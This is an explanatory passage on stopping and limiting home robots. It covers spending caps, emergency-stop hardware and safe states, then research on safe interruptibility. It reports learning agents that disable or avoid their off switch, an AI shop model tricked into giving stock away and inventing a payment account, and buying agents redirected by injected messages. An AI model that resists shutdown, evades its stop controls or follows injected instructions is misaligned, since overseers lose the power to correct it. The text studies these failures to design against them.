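Knight had a tool for monitoring its risk. But according to Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the firm hadn't linked the tool to the entry of orders, so trading didn't stop automatically when the total passed a preset threshold. The router kept trading while staff looked for the fault. A robot maker would repeat this mistake by showing the owner a graph of the robot's spending without also making payments stop automatically at a set limit.

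US regulators had already adopted the market access rule in 2010 to make brokers control such risks and so protect their own finances and those of others in the market, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*. Brokers must have controls designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be duplicates. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the rule, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013). WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists lessons from the case, including controls that halt a system when its own behaviour becomes abnormal.

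EU rules that have applied since 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. The rules also require the trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A similar limit would suit a home robot well. If the robot ordered the same item three times in a week, for example, its ordering could stop until the owner restarted it.

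A kill function can't sell back shares a firm has already bought, and someone has to decide to use it. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined incidents of AI harm and found that when someone could have stopped an economic harm but didn't, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional, not technical. The owner's agreements with her bank and the shop should therefore make clear who may hold a suspicious order. An automatic cap is still better at night, because nobody has to be awake to apply it.

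### Language models as shopkeepers and buyers

Language models can lose money without a fault as dramatic as Knight's. In spring 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. It sold goods below cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Its biggest loss came from buying a large batch of metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. The business started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

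In a later version, newer models mostly stopped making a loss in Anthropic's own offices. They did worse in late 2025, when journalists at The Wall Street Journal tried out the shop and persuaded the model to give its stock away. The model also bought a games console and a live fish, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Ordinary customers may not try as hard to trick a shopkeeper, but a robot that shops online will meet sellers who can profit from tricking it.

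Models can also be poor buyers. In a simulated market that Microsoft released in November 2025, buying agents tended to accept the first offer they received, even when waiting would have brought a better one. Attackers could also make some models, including GPT-4o, send all their payments to the wrong seller by putting instructions in messages. Those models are now old, and current ones may be harder to fool. But if a cap leaves a robot only €400 to spend, it can lose no more than that, whether the cause is a misread quantity, a bad bargain or a fraud.

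This is true only if the limit holds. In the Quoine case, the exchange took more bitcoin from the two customers than they had, which left their accounts with negative balances. A maker who gives the robot a prepaid account should check that the payment company will refuse an order the balance can't cover, rather than lend the owner the difference.

### When owners click without reading

Confirmations depend on the owner paying attention, and people soon learn to tap "yes" without reading. Suppose the robot asks 20 times a week and makes one serious error every two years. The owner will have approved about 2,000 good orders before the bad one arrives, and would have to be unusually careful to notice it. Professionals ignore messages too. Knight's staff received 97 automated emails about the router's error before the market opened and didn't act on them.

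A careless confirmation may also leave the owner worse off legally. Once she has approved the robot's order, it is harder for her to argue that it was unexpected. If she taps the wrong button on a shop's own confirmation screen, the US rule that excuses a person's typing errors won't help her, because the screen gave her a chance to correct the mistake.

The objection applies to frequent confirmations but not to rare ones. If the household places 150 orders a year and only five cost more than €100, the owner gets a request about every ten weeks and is more likely to stop and read it. The filter could also ask her to type the total instead of tapping a button, which is annoying but makes it hard to approve €160 for a week's chicken without noticing the amount.

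The maker also shouldn't let a confirmation override the cumulative limit. If the owner wants to spend more, she can pay for the item herself or raise the limit through her bank, in which case the increase takes effect the next day. Someone who depends on the robot for shopping may need help with this from a relative or the bank's staff. Even if the owner approves every request without looking, the robot can then commit at most €400 in 30 days, or nearly €4,900 over a year. She should choose a limit she could afford to lose every month until somebody noticed.

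## Building the stop and choosing the state it leaves

When the constraints fail and the home robot moves towards someone, a stop signal has to reach the motors. Engineers call it an emergency stop if a person sends it with a button or similar device, and a protective stop if a sensor or monitor in the machine sends it. Neither signal should pass through the planner, because the planner may be the part that has failed.

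### From the button to the motor

In a typical design, a press of the button works like this:

1. The owner hits a red button on the robot. Until then, a small current flows through two separate pairs of closed contacts inside it. The press forces both pairs apart. The contacts are normally closed so that a broken wire has the same effect as a press. If they were normally open, a broken wire would leave the owner with a dead button.
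2. The loss of current opens two switches in a safety relay, a device that only checks stop signals and passes them on. The metal contacts of an ordinary relay can weld together after many operations, and the machine then keeps running. A safety relay has two sets in a row, so one can weld and the other still breaks the circuit. It also blocks the next start if one is stuck.
3. The relay removes an enabling signal from the motor drives, the electronics that feed the motors by switching current on and off thousands of times a second. A function called safe torque off then blocks the switching, and the motors produce no force whatever the controller commands.
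4. Springs clamp brakes onto the wheels and the arm's joints. While the robot has power, electromagnets hold these brakes open, so they also close in a power failure.

The last step matters because safe torque off doesn't slow anything down. If friction alone slowed the robot at 0.2 m/s², it would roll another 2.5 m from its top speed of 1 m/s. An arm without brakes would sink under its own weight.

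A wireless button lets an owner stop the robot from across the room, but radio signals can get lost. To guard against this, the remote can send an "all clear" ten times a second, and the robot can stop if it receives none for 0.3 seconds. Perez describes a similar principle on London's Metropolitan Railway in 1898, where crews protected a stalled train by clipping small explosive charges to the rail behind it. A driver who set one off and then saw no further signal had to treat its absence as a danger signal. The drawback in a home is that a thick wall or a flat battery in the remote will also stop the robot.

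A dead man's switch lets a machine run only while someone holds the switch. Every walk-behind lawn mower sold in the US since 1982 has one, and the blades must stop within three seconds of release. Holding a switch all day while a robot tidies up would be impractical, but the design suits short, risky jobs, such as towing someone up a path. People do defeat these switches, sometimes by accident. In the Waterfall rail disaster near Sydney in 2003, the driver had a fatal heart attack and his slumped body kept the pedal down. Many trains therefore also require the driver to respond to a regular signal, and some have a pedal that must be held in its middle position for the train to run.

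### Three categories of stop

Engineers sort stops by what happens to the power. In a category 0 stop, as Schneider Electric defines it, the motors lose power immediately. In a category 1 stop, the motors keep power while they brake and lose it once the machine is still. In a category 2 stop, the machine brakes under control and the power stays on. The US standard NFPA 79 uses the same categories, according to Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*.

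SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches the stop categories to functions inside a motor drive. Safe torque off alone gives category 0. A timed version gives category 1 by braking first and removing the motor's force after a set delay. If the home robot takes half a second to brake, its maker might set the delay at 0.6 seconds. The drive then cuts the force on time even if the braking has failed, and the spring brakes take over.

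ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1. This makes sense because a fault can restart a motor that still has power. ManualsLib's *Product manual* for an ABB industrial robot controller describes separate inputs for protective stops, which presence sensors can trigger and which are also category 0 or 1. Category 2 is more useful for a pause, such as when the robot is holding a pan and waiting for the cat to move.

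For the home robot, category 1 is usually better than category 0 because the maker can choose how hard the robot brakes. When it brakes at 2 m/s², the surface of any oil in the pan tilts by about 12°. In a deep pan 28 cm across, the oil then stands nearly 6 cm higher at the front than at the back. Braking at 1 m/s² halves this difference, but the robot takes twice as long to stop.

### How often the stop may fail

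ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades a safety function from a to e by its chance of a dangerous failure per hour of operation. ISO 13850 requires at least grade c for an emergency stop, which means fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours. Grade d means fewer than one per million hours, and grade e fewer than one per ten million. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced a fast robot arm for use without a fence, with all 47 of its safety functions certified to grade d.

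A failure rate of one per million hours is nearly negligible for a single robot. A robot that is always on runs for 8,760 hours a year, so its stop would fail about once in 114 years. Across 10,000 such robots, about 88 stops would fail each year. Most of these failures would hurt nobody at first, because the button would not be needed right away.

Testing therefore matters as much as the grade. Suppose each household needs the stop once a year, at a random moment. If the stop is checked only at its yearly service, half a year will have passed on average since the last check, and the chance that it fails when needed is about 1 in 230. With a weekly test, the chance falls to about 1 in 12,000. Across 10,000 households, weekly testing would reduce failed stops from about 44 a year to fewer than one. Designers could enforce the test with little inconvenience by preventing the robot from starting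 on Monday mornings until somebody has pressed the button and reset it.

As with a checker's miss rate, trials alone can't establish such a low figure, since one robot would have to run for about 340 years without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of the parts, the number of duplicate channels and the share of faults that self-checks catch. They can't do this for a language model because it has no table of failure rates comparable to a relay's, which is a good reason to keep the model out of the stop circuit.

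### How far the robot travels before it stops

Even a working stop takes time. Suppose a sensor detects a person while the robot is moving at 1 m/s, and the brakes act 0.2 seconds later. The robot covers 0.2 m in that time. Braking from speed *v* at a deceleration *a* takes a further *v*²/(2*a*), which is 0.25 m at 2 m/s², so the robot travels 0.45 m in total between detecting the person and stopping.

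If the stop depends on a person who takes 1.5 seconds to see the danger and press a remote button, the robot travels another 1.5 m, for a total of 1.95 m.

The person in danger may also be walking towards the robot, say at 1.6 m/s, until the robot is still. The robot therefore has to begin stopping when the distance between them equals the distance it travels before it is still plus the distance the person walks in that time.

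| Stop | Time to standstill | Robot travels | Person walks | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor, robot at 1 m/s | 0.7 s | 0.45 m | 1.12 m | 1.57 m |
| Sensor, gentler braking at 1 m/s² | 1.2 s | 0.70 m | 1.92 m | 2.62 m |
| Sensor, robot at 0.3 m/s | 0.35 s | 0.08 m | 0.56 m | 0.64 m |
| Remote button, robot at 1 m/s | 2.2 s | 1.95 m | 3.52 m | 5.47 m |

Sensor error adds to these distances. Few kitchens are 5.47 m long, so a remote button can't protect against a collision at full speed. The protective stop has to do that, and even it needs 1.57 m of clear space, so the robot should already be moving slowly near people. Most of the separation in every row comes from the person's movement, so better brakes help less than one might expect. Even if the robot stopped instantly after the 0.2-second delay, it would still need 0.52 m.

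The emergency stop is useful for slower dangers, such as a robot steadily dragging a tablecloth with a kettle on it. The stop works only if somebody presses the button, and people often fail to do so.

### When standing still is dangerous

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop. A simple stop, as on an escalator, takes one press and usually makes everyone safer immediately. A sequenced stop, as in a chemical plant, has to follow a set order because an abrupt halt is dangerous. A networked stop, as on a railway, affects other machines that share the track. A distributed stop has to reach activity spread over several systems that different people control, as with software agents that use online tools. Stopping generally gets harder in that order, though Perez holds that plants and railways are hard in different ways rather than to different degrees.

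No moving machine is entirely simple to stop, not even an escalator. For ordinary halts, some escalators have a "glide stop", which slows the steps gently over as much as 60 inches (about 1.5 m). The emergency button stops the steps immediately, which can throw riders forward. The home robot driving with an empty gripper is similar, in that braking does little harm and the maker only has to choose how firmly the robot brakes.

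A humanoid robot that balances on two legs needs a stopping sequence, because it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), written for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, gives the average current humanoid as 163 cm tall and 66 kg. If a robot that size loses power, it may fall on a toddler, a pet or an old person and trap them. A drop of 0.8 m in its centre of mass releases about 500 joules, some 17 times the home robot's kinetic energy at top speed.

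The safe state for this humanoid is sitting, kneeling or lying down, and it needs power to get there. A maker could have it crouch within two seconds and then cut the power. The crouch relies on the controller, which may be faulty, so a separate timer should cut the power after two seconds whether or not the robot has finished crouching. The robot might then fall, but a thrashing robot could do more harm if it kept its power. A small reserve battery would allow a crouch after the main one fails, and joints that yield slowly without power would soften a fall. Even with these measures, it would be unwise for a child to stand closer to the robot than the robot's height.

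A drone is harder to stop safely because it has no stable position in the air. A 2 kg drone that loses power at 30 m hits the ground with almost 600 joules, ignoring air resistance. Hovering is a category 2 stop and lasts only as long as the battery. The usual safe state is on the ground, but the drone has to find a landing spot clear of people. A stop button that cuts the motors makes sense when the blades are spinning near someone's hand, but it is reckless when the drone is over a crowd. The maker may need separate commands to land and to cut the motors, with the second much harder to trigger in flight.

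Whether a robot holding a patient should let go or lock its joints when stopped depends on the patient's position. She would fall if it let go while lifting her out of bed, but she would stay trapped if it locked while pinning her against the bed rail. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to help elderly people out of bed, and note that holding a person is beyond the current standard for collaborative robots. Locking the joints is a reasonable default because a fall is immediate. A carer then needs a manual release that lowers or opens the arms without power, and the patient should be able to reach it too.

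Designers of chemical plants have dealt with this kind of problem for decades. Perez describes how they work out the order of a shutdown in advance and back it with several layers of protection, from operators responding to alarms to automatic valves and physical containment. Many plants are built so that a loss of power or signal moves them towards their safe state. The automatic layer can itself be attacked. In 2017, investigators found malware written to reprogram the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and they found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. A robot with a complicated stopping sequence has more software to protect than one with a plain relay, so software updates should not be able to affect the relay and timer.

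### The car that moved again

A machine can stop correctly and then do harm by moving to what its designers thought was a better place. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact and started the usual response, pulling over to the kerb, which dragged her about 6 m under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

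Pulling over is normally a good safe state for a car because it clears the road, but it was the wrong one here because the software didn't know where the pedestrian was. A stricter rule would be that after any contact with a person, the machine stays where it is until someone has checked around and underneath it. The home robot should follow this rule too, even if it blocks the hall.

Staying put can also cause problems in traffic. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo said its cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. The power cut produced so many requests at once that answers came late. Each car's pause was cautious on its own, but together the stopped cars made it harder for everyone to get through, potentially including ambulances.

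The Cruise car should have stayed still because it had touched someone, whereas the Waymo cars had not and should have kept moving. A stalled taxi that has not touched anyone and gets no answer to its request for help within, say, 30 seconds could creep to the side of the road, provided its sensors can confirm that the path is clear. Operators also need to plan for the worst hour, when hundreds of cars request help at once, because they can learn little about it from an average day.

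Railways handle the conflict by making the effect of a passenger's alarm depend on where the train is. According to Perez, on current British trains the alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform so that people can get off safely. This is sensible, but passengers need to know that somebody has heard them. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm but saw little or no response. They couldn't open the doors, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

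A robot that takes two seconds to reach its safe state could cause the same confusion. An owner who presses the button and sees no change may grab the arm. The press should therefore immediately trigger a light and a sound, through a circuit that doesn't depend on the planner.

### Stopping what the robot has started

Stopping the home robot is a domestic case of Perez's distributed stop, because the robot's activity extends beyond its body. When the owner presses the red button, the hob may still be on, the planner may be running on a server in another country, and an order for 400 chickens may be waiting at the payment filter. Cutting power to the motors does not affect any of these.

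Perez points out that a language model produces only output, which has no effect until another program carries it out. That program is conventional software, so someone can stop it by withdrawing a password or closing a connection, whatever the model produces. For the home robot, the button could also signal the payment filter to freeze spending and the server to cancel waiting tasks. The motors must stop without waiting for either to reply, because the internet connection may be down. The filter should also freeze spending by itself if the robot misses its regular check-in. The hob needs its own timer because a stopped robot can't turn it off.

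The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with over 100 contributors, includes a companion report on managing software agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define interruptibility as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the means of doing so. They advise developers to build these controls outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the system it runs on. They also recommend steps of increasing severity instead of a choice between doing nothing and shutting everything down. For the home robot, the steps might be:

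- Throttling: the robot slows to 0.3 m/s and can't place new orders.
- Pausing: it stops moving but keeps power and holds whatever it is carrying.
- Isolation: it also loses its internet connection and its access to the payment filter.
- Termination: it goes to its safe state, the motors lose power and the planner shuts down.

These steps suit automatic monitors, which can react to a small anomaly without making the robot abandon a task such as cooking dinner. But a frightened person who sees the robot heading for a toddler shouldn't have to choose from a menu, so the red button should always start the full stop, while an app can offer the milder steps.

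The word "reverse" is the most demanding part of the definition. Bengio and colleagues assign this duty to whoever controls the environment the agent runs in, and cite Google Cloud's idea of bundling an agent's actions into groups that someone can undo together. This could work for files and for orders that a shop hasn't yet shipped, but it can't undo a burn. Much of the industry material they cite is companies' own frameworks and policies, which are better evidence of what developers intend than of how often their stops work.

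### Keeping the robot safe after it stops

A safe state also has to last. On the evening of 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood on a slope at Nantes in Quebec, just over seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. As Perez recounts, its engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, and the rest of the force came from air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. Later that night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air slowly leaked away, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

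The firefighters had made the locomotive safe but had unknowingly removed part of what held the train. Canadian and US regulators responded with orders about securing unattended trains. Canada's transport department required railways to keep unauthorised people out of locomotive cabs and banned them from leaving locomotives unattended on main track while attached to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

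The home robot would make the same mistake if it relied on its motors to stay in place on a ramp. On a 5° slope, gravity pulls the 60 kg robot downhill with about 51 newtons, while rolling resistance might supply only 12, so it would roll as soon as the battery ran out. Spring brakes solve this, but a robot stopped in a doorway with locked wheels could take about 350 newtons to push aside, too much for many old people trying to get out of a burning kitchen. A lever that releases the brakes only while someone holds it would cut the force to about 12 newtons on a level floor.

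These cases suggest a procedure for the maker:

1. List the situations in which a stop could arrive, including those where the robot is carrying something, supporting someone, standing on a slope or has left an appliance running.
2. For each one, ask what would fall, roll, burn or trap someone if all power went at once. If nothing would, an immediate cut is acceptable.
3. Otherwise, find the nearest condition in which nobody depends on the robot's power, and a short sequence that leads to it. Reject any sequence that moves the robot through space its sensors can't confirm is empty.
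4. Give the sequence a time limit, and have a timer outside the controller remove power from the motors when it runs out.
5. Hold the final condition with parts that need neither power nor software, and check them against the steepest slope, the heaviest load and the longest likely wait for help.
6. Turn off, freeze or report everything else the robot has started.
7. Keep the robot stopped until a person has looked at it, dealt with the cause and deliberately started it again.

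If the third step has no good answer, the maker should keep the robot out of that situation. For example, the robot carrying an open pan of hot oil can brake gently, lock its arm and keep its gripper closed with a spring, but it will then stand in the kitchen for half an hour with scalding oil above the floor where a toddler plays. This is another reason to keep the pan on the hob until the oil has cooled.

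ISO 13850 requires the stop to remain in force until someone resets it by hand at the place where it was triggered. The reset permits a restart but must not cause one. These rules protect a person who is still freeing a sleeve from the robot's arm when someone in another room tries to restart it from an app. The robot also shouldn't start when power returns after a blackout.

Robots should restart more slowly after a fault in software that they all share. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 but let planes already in the air continue to their soonest planned landing. Perez notes that the regulator set no date for the fleet's return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying corrections that each aircraft had to receive before it flew again. A robot maker that needs to halt 10,000 robots at once could similarly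 let each one finish the short sequence to its safe state, since one of them may be supporting a person, and restart none without the corrected software.

### Standards for robots that can fall over

Most of these choices are easier for a wheeled robot that stays upright without power, and existing standards are largely written for such machines. BSI, the British standards body, described the gap for factories in its case for a new standard. The existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover factories. A separate ISO working draft for industrial mobile robots also excludes balancing machines.

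ISO is writing a standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, for robots with legs, wheels or other means of travel that could become unstable without power. It had reached consultation on a committee draft by June 2026. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it in February, when ZDNet Korea reported that they aimed to publish it around May 2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in January 2026 to adopt the standard in Europe.

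The standard will apply only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it won't cover a humanoid that cooks in someone's home. ISO refers makers of such robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for service robots. Prather and Keller argue that extending current requirements won't be enough for humanoids, and name stability as the main obstacle to their use. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, but that the use of key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

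China's industry ministry has drafted a plan for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, with safety governance among the subjects (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). But in June 2026 the same ministry started a programme to get humanoids into regular use in selected settings by the end of the year, with the capacity to deploy them on the scale of 10,000. On that schedule, many humanoids will be at work before the standards for stopping them exist.

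In the meantime, a company that sells a home robot has to set its own test. It could place a toddler-sized crash-test dummy near the robot, cut the power at random moments during ordinary tasks a few hundred times, and publish how often the robot fell on the dummy.

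## Keeping a learning robot from avoiding or seeking interruption

Even when a stop button works every time, using it can change how a learning robot behaves the rest of the time, because each stop becomes part of the experience the robot learns from.

Many robots learn by reinforcement learning. The software tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its estimate of how much reward that action leads to. In the simplest versions, the estimates form a table with one entry for each combination of situation and action. The robot usually takes the action with the highest entry for its current situation, but sometimes it tries another at random, which is called exploration. The designer specifies what earns reward, such as 10 points for a clear table and minus 1 for every second the robot takes, but not how to do the task.

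A stopped robot usually earns no reward. Suppose the home robot parks in front of the shelf where its owner keeps the remote stop button. She can't reach the button, so the robot finishes the job and collects the full reward. Riedl and Harrison (2017) warn in *Enter the Matrix* that after such an accident, a robot may come to prefer sequences of actions that block its button. Hiding the button from its cameras wouldn't prevent this, because the robot could still learn that it earns more after locking a certain door. Compensating the robot for lost reward is also difficult. If the compensation is too small, the robot still scores higher by avoiding the button, and if it is too large, the robot scores higher by getting itself stopped.

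### The robot that stayed indoors

Stops can also distort learning when the robot never goes near the button. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1.0 for carrying boxes in from outside, which matters more to the company. But it rains on half of the outdoor trips, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it receives 0 for those trips.

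For simplicity, treat each trip as a separate job. Going outside earns nothing by itself, so its estimated value depends on what the software counts as coming next. Two standard learning methods do this differently:

- Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually followed. Half the time this is carrying a box, worth 1.0, and half the time it is the shutdown, worth 0. The estimate for going outside settles at about 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so the robot stays in and sorts.
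- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available next, whether or not the robot took it. Outside, the best action is carrying a box, so the estimate stays at 1.0 and the robot keeps going out.

Sarsa's estimate can change quickly. If each trip moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest result, five rainy trips in a row lower it from 1.0 to 0.59 (0.9⁵). In the long run, the robot will prefer sorting if people interrupt more than 40% of its trips.

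The result for Q-learning holds only if the software records a shutdown as a separate action that the robot took outside, with its own entry in the table. If the software instead records that the robot tried to carry a box and earned nothing, the entry for carrying falls to 0.5 and the Q-learning robot also stays indoors.

Orseau and Armstrong therefore define a stop as an "interruption policy", a fixed behaviour, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff, that temporarily replaces the robot's own choices. The learning software treats these actions as if the robot had chosen them. A relay that cuts the motor power doesn't by itself record the stop as an action, so the home robot's relay would have to report each stop to the learning software over a one-way connection.

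Sarsa needs only a small change. In "Safe Sarsa", the software updates each estimate with an action drawn from the robot's own policy (its rule for choosing actions), even if the interruption forced a different action. In the warehouse, the drawn action is nearly always carrying a box, so the estimate for going outside returns to about 1.0.

### What safe interruptibility means

Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption by three things: a rule *I* for when it may start, the interruption policy, and a probability θ that it takes effect once triggered. For a simple button, *I* is 1 when someone has pressed it and 0 otherwise. The probability that the robot takes action *a* in situation *s* is then

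θ*I*(*s*) × π_INT(*a*|*s*) + (1 − θ*I*(*s*)) × π(*a*|*s*),

where π_INT is the interruption policy and π is the robot's own.

Safe interruptibility depends on how a robot's own policy would perform from the situations it reaches while people are interrupting it. In each situation, the reward that policy would collect if nobody ever interrupted it again is compared with the most that any policy could collect. The robot is safely interruptible if, for every triggering rule and every interruption policy, there is some schedule on which θ rises to 1 and the gap between these rewards shrinks to zero in the long run. A weaker version requires only the average gap to shrink to zero.

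A robot that learns to act as if it won't be stopped again neither avoids stops nor seeks them. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa have this property under certain conditions and that ordinary Sarsa doesn't. They also prove a weaker version for an idealised planning agent that no real computer could run. But that agent's model of the world leaves out interruptions, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that reasons about its own off switch. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky treats the problem as one part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building agents that let their makers correct mistakes.

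### A button that sometimes does nothing

The proofs require the robot to try every action in every situation infinitely often. If someone stopped it each time it reached the stairs, it would never learn what its other actions do there. So θ starts below 1, which means the robot sometimes ignores a press.

The schedule θ = 1 − *c*/√*n* satisfies the proof's conditions, where *n* is the number of times the robot has been in that situation and *c* is a constant of at most 1. With *c* at 1, the robot ignores one press in ten on the hundredth visit and one in a hundred on the ten-thousandth. Another schedule, θ = 1 − *c*/log *t*, depends on the total number of steps *t*. With *c* at 1, the robot needs about 10⁴³ steps to reach one ignored press in a hundred. A smaller *c* makes the button more reliable but slows exploration.

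No maker should sell a home robot with a stop button that sometimes doesn't work. The schedules for raising θ are cautious because they allow for an operator who tries to interrupt the robot at every step. Real systems could probably raise it much faster. A simpler solution is to let the robot explore in simulation, where an ignored press hurts nobody, and give the finished robot a button that always works.

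The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also assume a finite number of situations and a way to get from any situation to any other. The second assumption fails for the outcomes that matter most here, such as a death, which no sequence of actions can undo. Trying every action infinitely often would include carrying hot oil over the toddler. Because the guarantee concerns the long run, the maker can't use it to predict how a robot will behave after a month of learning.

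### What the robot doesn't learn from a stop

Orseau and Armstrong assume the designer has already chosen the right reward. The Q-learning robot in the warehouse will keep going out in the rain indefinitely, earning 0.5 per trip on average, which is less than it would earn by sorting. The company may want this, but it might prefer a robot that checks the weather.

A safely interruptible robot also doesn't learn from being stopped that an action is dangerous. If the owner presses the stop button as the home robot is about to spread soap on the top stair, it may do the same thing tomorrow. This is a serious drawback, but a robot that learned from every press might instead learn to mop when she is out and can't stop it. It seems better to keep stopping the robot separate from teaching it. The robot can log each stop for a person to review, and the maker can then change the reward or add a constraint.

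Orseau and Armstrong suggest that planned stops may need a completely different solution, and they leave the problem open. Their example is an interruption at two o'clock every night, for which the robot should prepare by leaving its work in a suitable state. Similarly, a home robot about to install an update should put down the pan first, but it can't prepare this way if it acts as though no stop will come.

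### When several robots learn together

A safely interruptible learning method can fail when other machines are learning nearby. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't dare to brake when the second car is very close, so that car learns to follow too closely and accept the small penalty for it. Adam's brake still works, but he is afraid to use it when he needs to on a snowy road. A single robot could similarly learn to carry hot oil to avoid being stopped, if its owner never pressed the stop button while it was carrying some.

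When several robots learn together, each robot's best policy depends on what the others do, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the original definition with two conditions. The robots must keep exploring every combination of situation and actions, and interruptions must not affect how a robot updates its estimates after a given situation and action.

Q-learning meets these conditions if every robot can see what all the others did and learns the value of their combined actions. It fails if each robot sees only its own actions. Suppose two robots are carrying a table round a kitchen island and earn a point only if both go the same way. Robot B currently prefers right but makes a random choice 20% of the time, so when Robot A goes left, they match 10% of the time. Now suppose people keep interrupting B to send it right. If 90% of these interruptions take effect, the matches fall to 1%. Robot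 A's estimate of the value of going left then falls, although nothing about the island has changed.

The proposed fix is to signal to every robot when any of them has been interrupted, and to leave the interrupted steps out of the learning. If a robot tips a pan and its owner then presses the button, the software must keep the tipping in the record and delete only the steps under interruption. Otherwise the robot would learn from data in which pans never tip. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove their results for tables of estimates and leave neural networks to later work.

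### Moving a stopped robot into a simulation

Riedl and Harrison keep the interruption out of the robot's experience. When someone presses their modified button, the robot's body halts and a person can steer it by remote control. Meanwhile, the learning software receives images and other sensor data from a simulated copy of the room, and its commands move a simulated robot. The software keeps collecting reward as if it had not been interrupted.

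The return has to be gradual, because the real robot may now be far from its work and would lose reward on the way back. The system therefore copies the control software. The copy drives the real robot back without learning, while the original continues to learn in the simulation. Once the real robot reaches a situation that gives the highest reward it has ever received, the system deletes the copy and reconnects the original.

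Riedl and Harrison tested this with Q-learning on a small grid. The robot earned 10 points for each step in its work cell and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. It trained for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps. A simulated person walked around and sometimes pressed a button that the robot could disable.

| When the person pressed the button | Robot's score | Robot disabled the button |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9,967 | No |
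| Only after training | 5,655 | No |
| During training, ordinary button | 9,945 | Yes |
| During training, simulation with gradual return | 9,967 | No |
| During training, simulation with immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The robot unsurprisingly learned to disable the button, because the detour lost it only 22 points, whereas interruptions lost it more than 4,000. It used Q-learning, but the ordinary button sent it away from its work, and the learning software didn't treat this move as the robot's own action. When the researchers moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for being elsewhere, the robot disabled the button every time under the immediate return, although that method looks adequate in the table. The gradual return still kept the robot from disabling the button.

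The perfect score in the fourth row includes reward from the simulation. The real robot spent 263 steps away from its work cell or travelling back to it. Riedl and Harrison do not prove that the method always works, and they say it gives no guarantee if the robot can inspect and change its own wiring or code.

A kitchen would also be much harder to simulate than a grid. The robot could learn to seek interruption if tasks were easier in the simulated kitchen, or to avoid it if they were harder. The gradual return is a poor fit for an emergency because it sends the robot back to the work that somebody has just stopped, so the return should wait for the manual reset.

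### Learning methods that work around a stop

Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether all learning methods can easily be made safe, such as policy search, which adjusts the robot's whole policy to raise its total reward instead of filling in a table. Langlois and Everitt (2021) found in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that policy search which simply maximises reward does adapt to interruptions. They also extended the result for Q-learning to any case where the robot's action differs from the one its policy chose, such as when a safety filter alters a command.

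One of their tests used the off-switch problem from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test worlds. The robot must cross a cell where it has a 50% chance of being held until the end of the trial, unless it first detours to a button that disables the interruption. It earns 50 points at the goal and loses 1 per step. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the direct route as 8 steps and the detour as 12, so a robot that reaches the goal scores 42 or 38. A robot held until the 100-step limit scores −100, which brings the direct route's average down to −29. The detour is therefore much better for a robot that takes interruptions into account.

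In another test, the robot could step on a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its movements became random. In this case, the robot should take that effect into account when deciding whether to step on the bottle.

| Learning method | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated with its own policy's next action | No | Yes |
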